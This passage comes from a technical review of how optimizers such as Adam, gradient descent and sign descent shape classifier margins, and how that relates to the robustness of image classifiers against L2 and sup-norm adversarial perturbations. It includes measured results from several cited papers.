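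At the transition, the classifier still has nearly the largest L1 margin. To raise the L2 margin clearly above that of every classifier with the largest L1 margin, Adam needs a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/c. The weights already have length of order log(1/c) at the transition, so turning them requires moving them a comparable distance, but the distance they travel from then on grows only logarithmically with the sum of the learning rates. If the learning rate decays like 1/t, the number of steps grows exponentially instead.

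The training point with one coordinate of 1 and 10,000 coordinates of 0.01 shows the size of the effect. With c = 0, Adam gives every coordinate the same weight, so the sup-norm margin is 0.0101, compared with 0.0198 for gradient descent. If c = 10⁻⁸, the loss is exponential, the learning rate is constant at 0.001, and we ignore the running averages, the strong coordinate supplies about 1% of the output until the loss approaches 10⁻⁶. Its share in the Euclidean solution is 50%, but it takes about 6 billion steps to reach even 25%, and the sup-norm margin is still only 0.013 at that point.

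Training on mini-batches can change which margin an optimizer favors. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the Euclidean max-margin classifier. For other data, the paper approximates the limit by a classifier that maximizes the margin in a norm that depends on the data. Signum, which uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, keeps its bias toward a large L1 margin at every batch size. Because large models are trained on mini-batches, the full-batch theorem for Adam may not accurately describe even linear classifiers trained this way.

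### Measured robustness of SGD and adaptive methods

*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows that, on a learning problem Wilson and colleagues designed to make adaptive methods generalize poorly, the SGD solution is also more robust to both L2 and sup-norm attacks than the one adaptive methods find.

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared SGD, Adam and the related method RMSProp on seven image data sets, mostly with convolutional networks. They used ordinary training and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows results for four of them: MNIST digits, small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and a ten-class subset of ImageNet (Imagenette).

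| Data set | L2 / sup-norm attack size | Clean accuracy, SGD / Adam | Under L2 attack, SGD / Adam | Under sup-norm attack, SGD / Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 / 0.1 | 98.7% / 99.1% | 66.3% / 54.7% | 31.5% / 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 / (2/255) | 90.2% / 90.7% | 37.6% / 29.6% | 21.3% / 13.9% |
| SVHN | 0.2 / (2/255) | 96.1% / 96.5% | 63.6% / 57.8% | 49.8% / 47.5% |
| Imagenette | 1.0 / (2/255) | 89.4% / 89.8% | 44.1% / 31.5% | 14.3% / 6.2% |

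SGD was the most robust in most of the paper's comparisons, although the paper's summary lists no exceptions. On CIFAR-100, for example, RMSProp reached 28.9% accuracy under the smallest L2 attack and SGD reached 28.5%.

These results agree with the linear theory, in which gradient descent gives the largest L2 margin and, for a single training point, a sup-norm margin at least as large as that of sign descent. But comparing these two methods does not measure how much the Euclidean bias itself reduces robustness to sup-norm perturbations. That would require a third method that favours a large sup-norm margin and fits the same data equally well.

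Ma and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on the frequencies in an image. They removed more than half of the frequency components from the training images, either the weakest ones or those with the highest frequencies. This had little effect on accuracy on unmodified test images. They also added random noise to the test images in one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band affected all the networks similarly. As the frequency of the noise increased, it soon had almost no effect on the SGD networks, but it could still harm those trained with Adam or RMSProp.

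They reproduced this effect in linear regression with three frequencies, one of which is always zero in the data. Gradient descent never changes the weight on the unused frequency, because the gradient for that weight is zero. Sign descent takes the sign of each gradient entry in pixel coordinates, so its updates can change that weight. In their simulation, the squared error under an L2 attack was 1.146 times as large for sign descent as for gradient descent. Whatever the norm of the attack, gradient descent has this advantage because it commutes with rotations of the input.

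Ma and colleagues multiplied bounds on the sensitivity of each network layer. SGD gave the smallest product on all seven data sets, but the product is a loose guide to robustness. On CIFAR-100, it was only 4% larger for Adam than for SGD (41.9 against 40.4), while Adam's accuracy averaged over the perturbations was 10 points lower.

Other choices can matter more than the optimizer. Adding batch normalization, which rescales activations using each batch's statistics, lowered the SGD network's CIFAR-10 accuracy under the same sup-norm attack from 21.3% to 9.1%. Ma and colleagues also took a vision transformer pre-trained with Adam and trained only its final classification layers on Imagenette. Clean accuracy exceeded 99% with every optimizer, but a sup-norm attack of size 1/255 reduced accuracy to 1.3% with SGD and 0.7% with Adam.

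### Objections to extending the linear account

Ordinary networks are also fragile to L2 attacks, which a mismatch with the sup-norm cannot explain. On CIFAR-10, an L2 attack of length 0.3 reduced the SGD network's accuracy from 90.2% to 16.3%, with a typical change of only 1.4/255 to each of an image's 3,072 numbers. Implicit bias could still contribute to this fragility, because the results on clustered data prove that a small parameter norm makes some ReLU networks fragile in L2. But that mechanism is separate from the norm mismatch, and it also contributes to failures under sup-norm attack. A network that withstood every L2 perturbation of length 0.44 on these images would also withstand every sup-norm perturbation of 2/255.

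Another objection is that training stops long before the limits in the theorems. This objection is weak for linear classifiers on high-dimensional noisy data, where gradient descent puts weight on the noise from the first step, and for Adam, whose bias toward the L1 margin appears early. It is stronger for neural networks. Lyu and Li's first saved network had already fitted the training set and reached a loss of 10⁻¹⁰, yet its normalized margin was only 1/21 of the last saved network's. A theorem about the limit may be largely uninformative about such a network. The finite-time result on feature averaging avoids this problem, but only for clustered data.

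The data may also offer only fragile features, in which case no optimizer could find a robust classifier. For some tasks, experiments rule this out, at least on the training images. The one-hidden-layer networks of Tsilivis and colleagues correctly classified every training image of a 2 or a 7 under sup-norm attacks of 0.2, so fitting those images did not require a fragile classifier. The frequency experiments of Ma and colleagues also suggest that the data do not force fragility, since networks with similar clean accuracy differed in their sensitivity to high frequencies. However, random noise is much weaker than an attack, and a network that ignores high frequencies may still be fragile at low ones. For a linear classifier, a convex solver can compute the best possible sup-norm margin, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the data from that of the training procedure. For photographs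 and deep networks, that margin is unknown.
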